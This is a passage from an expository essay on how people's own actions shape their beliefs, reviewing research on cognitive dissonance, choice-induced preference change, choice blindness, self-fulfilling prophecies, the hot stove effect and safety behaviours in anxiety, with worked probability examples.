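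Other psychologists questioned whether onlookers and participants reason alike. Jones, Linder and colleagues (1968), in *Internal States or External Stimuli*, argued that participants knew how they had felt beforehand, while Bem's onlookers did not. When they gave onlookers more of this information, the usual pattern no longer appeared. Bem and McConnell answered in 1970 with evidence that participants can't reliably recall their earlier attitudes either. People whose attitudes had shifted after writing an essay tended to remember having held the new attitude all along.

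The strongest early evidence that discomfort causes the change in attitude came from *Dissonance and the Pill* (Zanna and Cooper, 1974). People took a capsule with no active drug before writing an essay against their own view. Some were told that the capsule would make them tense, so they could blame it for any unease they felt. Their attitudes did not shift towards the essay, while those of people without this excuse did. Bem's theory doesn't explain the difference, since both groups could observe the same behaviour. But the experiment was small, and psychologists have since learned to distrust large effects from small groups.

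### Thirty-nine laboratories and the freedom to refuse

After the 1960s, researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their payment. They asked students to write in favour of a policy the students opposed. They told some students to write the essay and told others that it was entirely up to them. Both theories predict that the second group will change their opinions more. Festinger's followers argued that a person who felt free to refuse can't relieve her discomfort by blaming the experimenter. Bem would say that she has more reason to take the essay as a sign of her opinion.

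Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this prediction, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper. In that experiment, which assigned ten people to each group, the averages of the free and instructed groups differed by 2.4 standard deviations (d = 2.4). Two meta-analyses of such experiments had put the effect at 0.51 and 0.81.

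In the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. At nearly all the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments. One group had to write only in favour of the increase, after the experimenter reminded them that taking part was voluntary and had them sign a form. A second group had the same task but was simply told to begin. The third group was free to refuse and wrote about other topics that a future committee might consider. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and most of the laboratories had measured students' attitudes at least a week earlier.

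| Average | Free to refuse, wrote for the increase | Instructed to write for the increase | Free to refuse, wrote on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

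The students who could refuse felt freer, so the reminder worked. But they were no more favourable to the increase than students who had received an instruction (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). For the change since the earlier survey, the interval was −0.07 to 0.11. Excluding students who refused to write or ignored the instructions did not alter the result.

These intervals leave very little room for the predicted effect of free choice, at least for essays of this kind. A defender could point out that the instructed students still rated their freedom at 4.44 out of 9, so they did not feel wholly coerced, and that someone who felt no freedom at all might have changed less. But the reminder produced a difference in felt freedom of about three quarters of a standard deviation. If freedom mattered as much as textbooks said, a difference that large should have had a visible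 effect in a sample of almost four thousand people. The results also did not differ significantly between laboratories, several of which had obtained the classic effect before.

Writing in favour of the increase changed attitudes a little. Students in the first group finished about half a point higher than students who wrote on other topics (d = 0.26). The comparison with the third group matters because that group also moved upwards after the earlier survey. They had started at 1.62 on a scale that begins at 1, so most of them could only stay the same or rise.

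Vaidis and colleagues consider three explanations for the half point. One is dissonance in Festinger's original sense, which requires an inconsistency between belief and behaviour but no feeling of freedom. In support of it, both groups that wrote in favour of the fee increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the third group. Vaidis and colleagues think this counts against self-perception, because Bem's theory involves no unpleasant feeling. However, the discomfort could have accompanied the change in attitude without causing it. Among the students who freely wrote for the increase, those who felt more conflicted were less favourable to it afterwards, and the researchers found no sign that the discomfort produced the change. This doesn't refute Festinger, since students who hated higher fees would feel more conflicted and stay opposed.

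The second column of the table is a more serious problem for self-perception. An instruction to write for one side is close to an intervention, do(a), so an essay written on instruction is almost no evidence of its writer's opinion. If students took their essays as evidence of their own opinions, they should have given them more weight when they had been free to refuse, but they did not.

The remaining explanation is that the students persuaded themselves with the arguments they thought of. This explains why freedom made no difference, because a good argument for higher fees is just as good if its author had to write it. Finding such an argument can be a reasonable basis for changing one's mind a little. But the students looked for arguments on one side only, and anyone who searches for five minutes will probably find some. Vaidis and colleagues' experiment can't separate this explanation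 from dissonance, since everyone who produced arguments for the increase was probably also writing against their own opinion.

### Choosing between two art prints

Another line of research on dissonance began with Jack Brehm in 1956. In his method, the free-choice paradigm, people rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two that they rated or ranked similarly, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen object usually rises and the rejected one falls. Researchers call the total movement the spread, and for half a century they took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

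Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the rankings of chosen and rejected objects can spread apart even if choosing doesn't change people's preferences. The first ranking measures those preferences imperfectly, because people hurry or have trouble telling similar objects apart. The choice gives the researcher more information about the same preferences. The researcher then counts a movement as spread if the chosen object rises or the rejected one falls, so movements towards what people preferred from the start tend to count as spread.

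Suppose 100 people rank fifteen art prints, and each puts print A seventh and print B ninth. These first rankings contain errors, and 75 of the people really like A four places better than B, while the other 25 like B four places better than A. Everyone chooses the print they really prefer. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the second ranking is exact.

For the 75 who choose A, the chosen print's lead grows from two places to four, so the spread is 2. The 25 who choose B had first placed it two places behind and now place it four places ahead, so their spread is 6. The average is

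(75 × 2 + 25 × 6) / 100 = 3

Nobody has changed their mind. A's average lead across the whole group is still two places, as it was in the first ranking, because (75 × 4 − 25 × 4) / 100 = 2. But a researcher who compared the spread of 3 with zero would conclude that choosing had changed people's tastes.

Brehm's use of a control group does not solve the problem. Researchers who follow his method drop the people who chose the print they had ranked lower (about a quarter on average) and compare the rest with people who ranked the prints twice without choosing. In the example, the remaining 75 people have a spread of 2. The control group still includes people who would have chosen B, so its average lead does not change and its spread is 0.

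Chen and Risen find the same mistake in a study of four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). The researchers found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally and asked the child to choose between two of them. The child then chose between the rejected sticker and the third. Children picked the rejected one only 37% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that rejecting it had made it less attractive.

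But if the children had slight preferences from the start, 50% was the wrong baseline. Suppose the stickers are A, B and C, and a child chooses A over B. Of the six possible orders of preference, three put A ahead of B: ABC, ACB and CAB. C is ahead of B in two of these, so a child who never changes her mind will pick B over C about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

To separate the two effects, Chen and Risen asked everyone to make the choice but varied when they made it. In their first experiment, 80 people ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. In the second group, the choice could not have caused any change between the rankings because it came after both.

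The average spread was 2.20 places for people who made their choice after the first ranking and before the second, and 1.75 for people who chose after both, a difference well within what chance could produce. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in Brehm's way, they found a statistically significant "effect" of choosing.

In a second experiment, 100 people were certain to receive the print they chose, which gave them more reason to justify the choice. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards. This time the difference was just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, about half of the first group's spread came from choosing and half from preferences people already had.

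The researchers who used Brehm's method made the reverse of the imitator's mistake in the two-box game. They mistook evidence of people's preferences for something that had changed those preferences.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the general proof behind Chen and Risen's argument is mathematically incorrect, although a version of the result can be recovered. One step, the assumption that A's average lead will be the same in both rankings, looks unsafe because when measurements contain errors, a lead in the first ranking tends to shrink in the second. If each real preference in the example were a lead of one place instead of four, the 75 people would have a spread of −1, the 25 would have a spread of 3, and the average would be zero.

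Whatever the proof's limits, Chen and Risen's experiments show the artefact, because people's rankings spread apart before they chose. The assumption about the average lead also held up in both experiments. Among people who had not yet chosen, the seventh print's lead over the ninth shrank by only about 0.1 places in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second, calculated from their figures.

Later researchers used designs that avoid the artefact. In one, people choose between objects they can't see. Such a choice cannot reveal which object they prefer, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that ratings have still spread apart afterwards. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the artefact-free studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that choosing itself changes preferences.

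So the effect Brehm looked for probably exists, but it is smaller than his method suggests. The meta-analysis does not settle what causes it. People may be relieving discomfort or inferring their taste from their choice. They may also look at two prints more carefully when they have to pick one, and learn something about what they like.

Blind choice is the clearest case for studying self-generated evidence. Someone who picks without seeing the options is in effect choosing at random, so her pick carries no information about which one she would enjoy. She may then like the chosen option better because she takes her pick as a sign of her taste, which is the imitator's mistake, or because the option is now hers, which involves no inference.

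### Defending an answer one never gave

In ordinary experiments, people's actions partly reflect their opinions. Researchers in Sweden removed this connection by misinforming people about what they had chosen. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and asked the person to explain the choice.

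People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some of their reasons could not have been the reasons for their original choice. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall's group call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

The swap can also change later choices. When the researchers showed people the same pairs again, they became more likely to pick the face they had wrongly believed they chose. Chen and Risen's artefact cannot explain this shift, because people's original choice suggests that they preferred the other face.

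Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) applied the method to politics in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people marked their opinions on current political issues. The researchers secretly moved some of the answers to the opposite side, then showed the answers to the participants. One group only had to confirm the answers, while another also had to give arguments for them. People corrected about half of the altered answers.

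The researchers asked for the same opinions again later in the session and a week afterwards. Attitudes in both groups had shifted towards the false answers, considerably more among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern. People with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

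A person who finds an answer on a form she filled in usually has good reason to believe that she gave it. She is like the woman who finds the slip of paper she wrote after glimpsing a prize, except that the researchers have changed what she wrote. If she has forgotten why she answered as she did, it is reasonable for her to trust the record, and the researchers are mostly responsible for the resulting error.

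The group who gave arguments had both the false record and the new arguments they had added to it. Perhaps some of these were good arguments they had not considered before, but they had looked for them on one side because they thought it was theirs. Later they could count both the answer and the arguments for it as evidence, although the arguments existed only because of the answer. Researchers can use the same design on language models by planting an answer in the model's context.

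The shift was still present after a week, which makes mere politeness a less likely explanation. Someone who noticed the false answer but did not want to embarrass the experimenter would have little reason to repeat it then. She might still want to appear consistent, however, and the study again measured her attitude by what she marked on a form.

### Debaters who don't choose their side

At debating competitions, the organisers announce a motion and randomly assign each team to argue for or against it. Debaters know they did not choose their side, so a debater assigned to defend the motion learns nothing from this about whether it is right. In the notation of the two-box game, the organisers have set her side by do(a).

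Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) used this arrangement in *Self-Persuasion*, a set of field experiments at international debating competitions. They asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion and rewarded accurate answers. Because sides were assigned at random, debaters for and against the motion should have held the same beliefs on average before they knew their side. Any consistent difference afterwards must come from being assigned a side or from what the debaters did because of it.

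The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards those that favoured the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in that side's position. The effects were smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of debate and when the researchers multiplied the reward for accuracy by ten.

The gap between the two sides' beliefs remained after an hour of debate in which skilled opponents presented their best arguments, and this is the most informative part of the result. While preparing, debaters look mainly for points that help their own side, and this selective sampling should push their beliefs apart even if they judge each point fairly. But hearing the opposing case should largely correct that, so the debaters must have given the two sides' arguments different weight, or remembered their own better. They may also have discounted their opponents' arguments,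 reasoning that any competent debater can make a case for anything, and forgotten to apply the same discount to their own.

The larger reward makes it less likely that debaters were only pretending to be convinced, since a person who knew the better answer would have lost money by giving the other. It does not explain why they persuaded themselves. One theory is that people persuade others more easily when they believe what they say, so debaters benefit from being convinced. But experienced debaters may also come to believe their case because they have spent time thinking about it.

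### Estimating a direction after judging it

Similar effects appear in judgements about what people see, where nobody has an opinion to defend. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), in *A New Perceptual Illusion Reveals Mechanisms of Sensory Decoding*, showed people a cloud of moving dots next to a reference mark. People first judged whether the direction of motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of the mark, then indicated the exact direction. Their estimates were too far from the mark, on the side they had just chosen.

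Jazayeri and Movshon explained this by how the brain interprets signals from its nerve cells. Relying on cells tuned well to either side of two nearby directions helps the brain tell them apart, because these cells' responses differ most between the two. If the brain estimates the exact direction from the same cells with the same weights, the estimate will lean outwards.

Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli proposed a different explanation in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception* (2007). In their model, a person who has judged the direction to be clockwise goes on to estimate it as if that judgement were certainly correct. Let θ be the true direction, m the noisy impression the person has of it, and C the category, clockwise or anticlockwise. A person who took account of all the uncertainty would average over both categories:

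P(θ given m) = Σ P(θ given m, C) P(C given m)

A self-consistent observer, as Stocker and his colleagues call it, uses only the chosen category Ĉ:

P(θ given m, C = Ĉ)

Suppose that there are four possible directions, at −3, −1, +1 and +3 degrees from the mark, where positive numbers are clockwise. After a brief look, the person's impression gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The chance that the direction is clockwise is 0.6, and the best estimate, if the person aims to keep the average squared error as small as possible, is

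(−3 × 0.1) + (−1 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.4) + (3 × 0.2) = 0.4 degrees

The person says "clockwise". If they treat this as settled, they rule out the two negative directions, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 2/3 and 1/3. The estimate becomes (1 × 2/3) + (3 × 1/3), or about 1.7 degrees. It has changed because the person turned a probability of 0.6 into 1 without looking again, much as the imitator in the two-box game did when it conditioned on its own coin toss.

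Luu and Stocker (2018) tested the model with tilted lines in *Post-Decision Biases Reveal a Self-Consistency Principle in Perceptual Inference*. Across three experiments, the model accounted well for how people's estimates shifted. The estimates also agreed very often with the category people had named. Luu and Stocker argue that this is hard to explain if people make the estimate independently of the judgement, because memory fades a little in between and some estimates should then fall on the other side of the reference. They compare the shift to the changes in preference that dissonance researchers study, and suggest that the same tendency to avoid conflicting interpretations may cause both.

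Treating the judgement as certain usually makes estimates less accurate, but it can help. Qiu, Luu and Stocker (2020) simulated such observers in *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*. Accuracy fell overall but improved for directions far enough from the mark that the first judgement was rarely wrong. The improvement was larger when the memory of the stimulus faded before the estimate. Like the slip of paper, the judgement then preserves some of what the person saw but can no longer recall. Ideally, the person would give the judgement the weight it deserves, which is 0.6 in the example.

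Other experiments suggest that making a judgement changes how people handle later evidence. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, showed people two clouds of moving dots, one after the other. After the first cloud, people judged which side of a reference its direction lay on. After the second, they estimated the average direction of both.

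People's estimates responded more strongly to the second cloud when its direction agreed with their first judgement than when it disagreed. This difference would not appear if the first judgement only shifted the final estimate by a fixed distance. A model in which the first judgement increases the weight people give to agreeing evidence fitted the results better than several alternatives.

Unequal weights can mislead a person even if the first judgement doesn't directly add to their confidence. Suppose the person later receives two equally strong pieces of evidence, one multiplying the odds of a hypothesis by 3 and the other dividing them by 3, which should cancel. If they count the piece that agrees with their first judgement one and a half times, it multiplies the odds by 3 to the power of 1.5, or about 5.2. Together the two pieces then raise the odds by a factor of about 1.7, and every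 further balanced pair would raise them again.

The two accounts may both be correct, since Stocker and his colleagues mostly study how people interpret something they have already seen, while Talluri and colleagues study how people use new evidence. The accounts differ in how easily a person could recover from a wrong first judgement. In *Categorical Judgments Do Not Modify Sensory Representations in Working Memory* (2021), Luu and Stocker had people reverse an incorrect judgement before giving their estimate. The estimates showed no trace of the original mistake, so people had apparently kept their impression intact and used the judgement only to interpret it. Someone who gave too little weight to new evidence as it arrived may have retained less information to reconsider.

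## How acting on a belief changes the evidence a person meets

In most of life, what someone does about a belief affects what they see next, unlike when they judge a cloud of moving dots, which looks the same whatever they answer. They can therefore judge every observation fairly and still keep a false belief, because their own behaviour has changed the facts or hidden some of them.

### A bank run and a telephone call

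In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagines a flourishing bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. The bank can meet ordinary withdrawals, but no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. People who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and the bank fails within two days.

Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief like this, which is false at first but leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He observed that someone who spread the rumour will cite the collapse as proof that he was right all along, and called the result a "reign of error". But a large enough run breaks sound and unsound banks alike. If the probability of failure during a run is close to 1 for both, the likelihood ratio is also close to 1, so the collapse is almost no evidence about the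 state of the bank before the run.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes that Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they broke strikes. Many Black workers did break strikes, because employers facing a strike offered them jobs they could not get elsewhere. The unionists had observed real strikebreaking but overlooked how excluding Black workers helped cause it. Merton points out that strikebreaking by Black workers had almost disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. This supports his explanation, although unions may have admitted Black workers first where relations were already better.

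Psychologists call it "behavioural confirmation" when one person's expectation changes how another person behaves. Darley and Gross (1983) cite a 1977 experiment by Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid, who arranged telephone calls between 51 pairs of students, each a man and a woman who had never met. Before the call, each man received a photograph that he thought showed his partner. It really showed another woman, whom other students had rated attractive or unattractive. The women knew nothing about the photographs.

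The researchers recorded the two voices separately. Judges listened to the women's half of each conversation without knowing which kind of photograph the man had seen. They rated the women as friendlier and more sociable when their partners had expected an attractive woman. Since the researchers had assigned the photographs at random, the two groups of women should have been equally friendly on average before the calls. Other judges, who heard only the men, rated those who expected an attractive partner as warmer.

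A man who hung up thinking that attractive women are friendly had heard real friendliness, but he overlooked his own manner as a cause of it. According to *Interpreting interpersonal behavior* (1986), people also tend to find what they expect because they process information selectively. Selective processing can't explain the judges' ratings, because the judges had no photograph to give them expectations.

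The effect can outlast the conversation. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, observed people with two partners in turn. People were more hostile towards the first partner if that partner had expected them to be hostile. They stayed more hostile towards the second, who had no such expectation, only if they had taken their response to the first partner's suspicion as evidence of their own character.

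Some social psychologists think their field has greatly exaggerated the power of self-fulfilling prophecies. Strangers on the telephone know almost nothing about each other, while people's expectations of those they know are often accurate. An accurate expectation comes true without causing the outcome. To tell accurate expectations from self-fulfilling ones, researchers have to assign the expectations, as Snyder and his colleagues did with the photographs.

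### A restaurant that people don't go back to

Acting on a belief can keep it from being corrected, even when the action only changes what the person sees. Suppose that each visit to a restaurant is good with probability 0.7. People judge it by the share of their own visits that were good, and anyone whose first visit is bad never returns. Then 30% of first-time visitors conclude that the restaurant is never good, and they keep that belief because they don't go back. The other 70% are too optimistic at first, because their one visit was good, but they return, have some bad meals, and eventually settle on an estimate close to 0.7.

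If someone later surveyed everyone who had tried the restaurant, the average estimate would be

(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.49

Everyone would have reported their meals honestly, and the survey would still make the restaurant look much worse than it is.

Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. They call this the hot stove effect. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options. A restaurant that always serves average meals gives customers no reason to leave. One that alternates unpredictably between excellent and terrible meals may be just as good on average, but it loses the half of its customers whose first meal is terrible.

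Quick learning makes the problem worse. If diners gave up only when their first two visits were both bad, just 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3) would leave with a falsely low opinion. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning, and even unreliable memory, make people more willing to try risky and new things. But they also make people persist longer with poor options. At a restaurant where only 20% of visits are good, 64% of newcomers would leave after two visits if it took two bad ones to put them off, while 80% would leave after the first if one bad visit were enough.

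Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who don't avoid an option completely but choose it less often when they think it is worse. Suppose everyone returns to the restaurant, but those who had a good first visit go nine more times and those who had a bad one go only once more. The first group's average estimate will be 0.73 and the second group's 0.35, for an overall average of about 0.62. Both groups' estimates are moving towards 0.7, but the pessimists' are moving more slowly because they have made fewer visits.

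Denrell has used the same mechanism to explain discrimination and favouritism towards one's own group. Someone who has an unpleasant first encounter with a member of another group may avoid its members afterwards, and so never have the ordinary encounters that would correct the impression. The impression can persist without any change in the other group's behaviour, whereas in Merton's example the unionists made strikebreaking more common.

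Avoiding the restaurant can be a reasonable decision. If restaurants range evenly from always bad to always good, those where a person's first meal was bad are good on only a third of later visits on average, and she may do better elsewhere. But she has no reason to grow more confident that the restaurant is bad as time passes, because she eats no more meals there while she stays away. If she thinks the place must be terrible because she has avoided it for ten years, she is using her own avoidance as evidence.

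### Blaming the team

The diners who returned to the restaurant learned the truth because they interpreted their meals correctly. But more experience can make a person's beliefs less accurate if she starts with a mistaken idea of what causes the results. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) analyse this problem mathematically. Their example is a team member who overrates his own ability. When the team does worse than he expected, he concludes that his teammates are less talented or lazier than he thought. He takes more control, which makes the team perform worse, and he blames his teammates for that too.

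In one version of the model, average output is

Q = a + φ − L(e − φ)

Here a is the person's ability, φ is a fact about his surroundings that he has to learn, and e is his action. The best action is e = φ, and L is the loss from choosing anything else. To apply this to the team, let φ be his teammates' ability and e the amount of work he leaves to them. Suppose that his ability and theirs are both 0, but he is certain that his own is 1. Let the loss be half the distance between e and φ.

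He starts with the correct belief about his teammates and delegates the right amount, so output is 0, but he expected 1. Since he never doubts his own ability, he looks for a value of φ that would explain the result. The equation 1 + φ − 0.5 × |0 − φ| = 0 gives φ = −0.67. He then delegates less because he now thinks his team is weaker. The table shows how this continues, under the simplifying assumption that he keeps to each action long enough for luck to average out and then revises his belief to fit the latest results.

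| Stage | Work he delegates | Output he expects | Output he gets | His new belief about the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| 3 | −1.11 | −0.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| In the long run | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If company rules had fixed how much he delegated, his belief would have stopped at −0.67. His error was three times as large because he was free to act on what he "learned". Heidhues and colleagues also prove that people end up further from the truth when mistakes cause larger losses. If the loss in the example were 0.8 times the distance instead of 0.5, his belief would fall to −5.

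In the long run he expects an output of −1 and gets it, so nothing prompts him to reconsider. His early results, when he delegated more and the team did better, contradict his present belief, but they make up a shrinking share of his record. He could find out more by delegating as much as he did at the start, because he would then predict an output of −2 and get 0. Even then he would underrate the team by 0.67 unless he also reconsidered his own ability.

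Underconfidence does much less harm. Suppose he thinks his ability is −1. An output of 0 is then better than he expected, so he concludes that his teammates are excellent (φ = 2). He gives them more work than they can handle, output falls to −1, and he lowers his opinion of them to 0.67, where it stays. The disappointing results of his mistake reduced his excessive optimism about the team, whereas the overconfident man's disappointing results confirmed a belief that was already too low.

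The model makes the strong assumptions that the person never revises his view of himself and that the best action depends more on the surroundings than on his ability. If the best action depends only on the team's total ability, including his own, his two errors cancel and he chooses correctly.

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the model with 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn. The men took an intelligence test and, a week later, indicated how they thought they ranked. They then guessed hidden numbers between −10 and 10, with four guesses for each. After a guess, a man saw a payoff that was higher if he had ranked well in the test, if the hidden number was high, and if his guess was close to it. The researchers gave everyone tables for working out which combinations of rank and number fitted the payoff, so poor arithmetic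 should not have mattered much.

Of the 171 men, 79 had overestimated their rank, by about 30 percentiles on average. They began with a guess of zero, as the researchers had advised. Their second guesses were on average 3.7 below the hidden number, their third 4.2 below and their fourth 4.5 below. Men who had underestimated their rank were on average 3.1 too high on their second guess and about 1.6 too high by their fourth. The model predicts this pattern of overshooting and correction. In a control condition, the later payoffs depended only on the first guess, so a man's new guesses could not affect what he saw. The overconfident men in this condition showed no sign of drifting further after their second guess.

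Most of the overconfident men's error was present in their second guess, before any mistaken action had affected their payoffs. Acting on the error added only about 0.8. The effect was around 40% smaller than the model predicted, partly because some men revised their opinion of themselves, but almost 80% of those who began overconfident were still overconfident at the end. In a later experiment with 155 people, the payoffs depended on a stranger's test result. Overconfident people were then more willing to lower their estimate of that person's ability, and drifted less. The wish to think well of oneself, which also seemed to matter in the tests with an answer key, may therefore help sustain the cycle.

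### Precautions that prevent a test

A person with an anxiety disorder may face the situation she fears hundreds of times and remain afraid. In 1991 the British psychologist Paul Salkovskis argued that this happens partly because of safety behaviours, which are precautions against a feared event. In *Behavior as information*, Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout (2012) give as examples repeated hand-washing, avoiding eye contact at a party, and carrying a phone or tranquillisers in case of a panic attack. Such precautions are sensible when the danger is real, but they prevent the person from finding out when it isn't.

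Suppose a woman believes that she will faint in a crowded shop unless she sits down when she feels dizzy. Each time she feels dizzy, she sits down and doesn't faint. This outcome is equally probable whether sitting down prevented a faint or she would not have fainted anyway, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a hundred such trips should not change her belief.

In practice her belief may grow stronger, because she can count each trip as a narrow escape. She thinks her prediction is what Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes people's behaviour so that it doesn't come true. Gangemi and colleagues write that precautions may also maintain fear by using up attention that the person could give to the situation itself, and by making her more alert to possible threats.

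Some experiments support the view that precautions do harm. Gangemi and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Sloan and Telch treated anxious people with exposure, having them face what they feared. Those encouraged to use safety behaviours were more afraid afterwards than those encouraged to focus on the threat and reconsider it. In a 2008 study, Deacon and Maack had people without a disorder clean and wash as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder do. After two weeks, the participants feared contamination more and overestimated its dangers more.

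### "I ran away, so there must have been danger"

The people in the washing study knew they were washing because researchers had told them to, so their washing was no evidence of contamination. They may have become more afraid because they spent two weeks thinking about germs. But Gangemi and colleagues suspected that some anxious people treat a precaution as evidence of the danger it guards against. One of their patients, who had panic disorder, cited his escape as clear evidence that he had been losing control: "I ran away from the room so fast".

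To test this, they gave sixteen short stories to 31 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 22 with panic disorder, 17 with social phobia and 31 without a disorder. The readers had to imagine that each story was happening to them. In one, you are cooking for your family with an infected wound on your hand. In the safe version, you remember a documentary explaining that this is harmless. In the dangerous version, you remember a doctor warning you about passing on hepatitis B. Each version ends with you either continuing to cook or washing your hands repeatedly. After each story, readers marked how dangerous the situation was on a 100-millimetre line.

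Washing your hands in the story doesn't change the information in the documentary. Eighteen psychotherapists who rated the stories for objective danger gave similar ratings with and without the precautions. The people without a disorder also relied mainly on the information about danger. The anxious people relied on both that information and the precautions, so a situation seemed more dangerous to them if they had imagined taking a precaution in it. For those with social phobia or obsessive-compulsive disorder, this happened only with stories about their own kind of fear.

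Van den Hout and colleagues (2014), in *Behavior as information about threat in anxiety disorders*, repeated the study with new patients and controls. They reported the support for their hypothesis as a Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio for one hypothesis against another given all the data. The Bayes factor was 3.31 for the 2012 results and 2.34 for the new ones, which multiply to about 7.75. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 89% confident that anxious people make this inference more than others do. This is moderate support, and it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

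The inference is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a calm person runs from 90% of dangerous situations and 5% of safe ones. If she finds herself running before she knows why, the likelihood ratio is 18, and she has excellent reason to think she noticed something. An anxious person may run from 95% of dangerous situations and 80% of safe ones, which gives a ratio of about 1.2, so her running is almost worthless as evidence. If the two studies are right, anxious people rely on this inference most, even though it is least reliable for them.

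A later study, *From Bad to Worse* (Spix, Melles and Jansen, 2023), found no such difference between patients and others. It used the same method with 108 women who reported having an eating disorder and 82 who did not. In one story, you come home, eat two small pieces of chocolate, and then either watch television or make yourself vomit. Both groups rated situations as more threatening when they included behaviour like vomiting, and by about the same amount. The behaviour increased the ratings more when the situation was otherwise safe, which makes sense if people rely on behaviour mainly when they have little other evidence.

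But making oneself vomit is harmful in itself, so a healthy reader could rate that ending as more dangerous without inferring anything about chocolate. Hand-washing raises this problem less, so the earlier studies are better evidence that people infer danger from behaviour. Even in those studies, readers who imagined washing frantically may also have imagined feeling frightened, and judged the danger from the fear. Gangemi and colleagues cite earlier work in which anxious patients used their own anxiety as evidence of danger. In all three studies, people only imagined the behaviour, and they may reason differently after actually running out of a room.

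### Acting as if the threat were absent

Whatever keeps the fear going, the woman in the shop lacks evidence of what happens when she feels dizzy and stays on her feet. Cognitive therapists help patients get this evidence through behavioural experiments. The patient states what she expects to happen, gives up the precaution for a while, and compares the result with her prediction. She acts as if the threat were absent, though she may still believe in it. In Alston's terms, she tries out a working hypothesis without accepting it.

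Suppose she fears that she would faint on four out of five occasions if she stayed standing, and she is 80% sure that this fear is justified. If it is unjustified, she will never faint. Each time she stays standing, not fainting is five times as probable if the fear is unjustified (1 against 0.2). Her confidence in the fear should drop from 80% to 44% the first time she doesn't faint, to 14% the second time and to 3% the third.

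Only what happens after she decides to stay standing counts as evidence, because she made that decision on a therapist's suggestion. This makes the exercise very different from Pascal's advice to the unbeliever, which was to go to mass until he believed, whatever happened there. It is closer to the player's approach of acting as if the prize were in box 1 and then looking inside.

She should state her prediction before the test, because otherwise she can easily explain the result away. If she decides afterwards that she had an 80% chance of staying on her feet even if her fear was justified, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, and her confidence drops only to 76%. She and the therapist also need good independent reason to think that the precaution is unnecessary, since someone with a heart condition that causes fainting should sit down.

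Salkovskis's argument suggests that patients should give up their precautions as soon as possible. Other researchers disagree, and the introduction to *Behavior as information* describes several experiments that support them. Milosevic and Radomsky (2008) had people with a mild fear of snakes approach one, some with protective equipment such as gloves and some without. Fear fell by similar amounts in both groups. Hood and colleagues (2010) found that people who feared spiders also improved with or without protective clothing. Rachman and colleagues (2011) reported similar results for fear of contamination, as did a replication by van den Hout and colleagues that year. These researchers recommend "judicious" use of safety behaviours, especially early in treatment, when patients might not tolerate exposure without them.

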